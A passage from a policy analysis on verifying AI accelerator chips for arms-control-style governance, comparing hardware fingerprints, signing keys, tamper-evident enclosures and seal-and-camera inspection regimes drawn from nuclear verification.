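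In the 1990s Sandia National Laboratories developed a tag that, like a chip fingerprint, relies on randomness. Inspectors apply a clear adhesive containing tiny reflective flakes, and a camera records the random pattern of reflections under light from four angles. On an accelerator, the tag would identify the surface it sticks to. If that surface is the metal lid, a holder who moved the lid to another chip would move the tag with it.

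Intrinsic tags avoid this weakness by using the item's own material. Argonne National Laboratory worked on a method in which inspectors take a plastic cast of a small patch of an item's surface and later compare casts under an electron microscope. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Nuclear Disarmament* (2003) describes a method that uses ultrasound to read a pattern inside the material. In a blind test, the testers had to recognize one item among five inert training units. The laboratory concluded with high confidence that the system could perform well at confirming that an item is genuine, but the test used even fewer items than the 24 GPUs in Tee and Happel's test.

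An inspector who fingerprints a metal casing brings the instrument, puts it on the surface and reads the result, while the casing takes no active part. When a program takes an accelerator's fingerprint, the accelerator runs the test and reports the answer through firmware and a server that others control. Measuring the accelerator with a magnetic probe on a test bench is closer to the arms-control methods and would be harder to fool, because the accelerator would not report its own result. However, researchers have not yet shown that such a probe can identify accelerators.

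Arms control also has a method for cases where the host does not want anyone to touch the item. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* revisits the "buddy tag", an idea from the early 1990s. Each warhead has a separate tag that never touches it, and the host must show a tag for every warhead at a short-notice inspection. Such tags could reveal that a data center has more accelerators than it declared. They would be less useful against a holder who has sold some accelerators and moves the rest between two sites, because the tags could move with them. Inspecting both sites at once would catch that holder without identifying any chip.

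### A second check, or better keys and seals?

A signing key is a better identifier than a fingerprint in most respects. It gives the same result whatever the chip's temperature or age, and it can distinguish any number of chips. The inspector stores only the public key, which is harmless if leaked, whereas a leaked file of seeds and fingerprints would let the holder prepare answers. A signature is also far faster than a three-second race, so it suits location checks.

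A fingerprint would help if someone had copied the key. A copied key produces valid signatures, so the inspector could not detect the copying from the signature alone. A second H200 carrying the key would still have its own fingerprint, so its holder would have to defeat both checks. Baker and colleagues build their scheme from largely independent layers so that one can catch what another misses. A fingerprint check needs only software and some enrollment time. The table shows how an inspector might interpret the two results together.

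| Signature | Fingerprint | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Match | The enrolled chip, unless the holder has defeated both checks | Check the firmware report and the seals |
| Valid | No match | A copied key in another chip, or an effect of heat, wear or noise | Read again, then use the test bench |
| Invalid | Match | The enrolled chip with faulty or altered firmware | Have the manufacturer examine the chip |
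| Invalid | No match | A different chip, or a serious fault | Treat the chip as missing until the holder accounts for it |

The fingerprint is useful in the second row, where the inspector would otherwise accept the chip because of its signature. But if copied keys are rare, most results in that row will be false alarms, and each one can lead to opening a rack.

There are good arguments for spending money on protecting keys instead of red-teaming fingerprints, since inspectors need the keys anyway to check firmware. A state that can extract a key from a chip may also be able to model its fingerprint, and the second check would then give false comfort. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. By that standard, a negotiator should give no weight to an untested fingerprint.

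A sealed enclosure that wipes the key or disables the chip when someone opens it would protect more than the chip's identity, because it guards the key, the board and the memory together. Scher and Thiergart rate such enclosures as moderately feasible and one to five years away. They estimate that a version holding both the accelerator and a small secure processor would take one to two years to develop and about a year to produce in quantity and fit to existing chips. Inspectors would have to reach every chip once, and each side would have to trust that the other had not built in a way to get the key out. Happel works at TamperSec, which Scher and Thiergart cite for work on this kind of protection, so he has a professional interest in this question.

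Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, rather than to withstand every attack. The IAEA seals containers and films storage areas, and if neither the seals nor the footage shows any access, it treats its earlier count as still valid. An inspector could meet the same standard by verifying the keys and fingerprints once, sealing the racks, installing cameras, and reading fingerprints again only where a seal is broken, a camera has a gap in its record, or a technician has replaced a part.

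This would spare the holder most of the downtime and make alarms easier to interpret, because each would concern a rack the inspector already had a reason to examine. A remote check has no seal or camera to back it up, so until skilled attackers have tried and failed to fake the fingerprint, an inspector should treat a remote match only as a supplement to the key.
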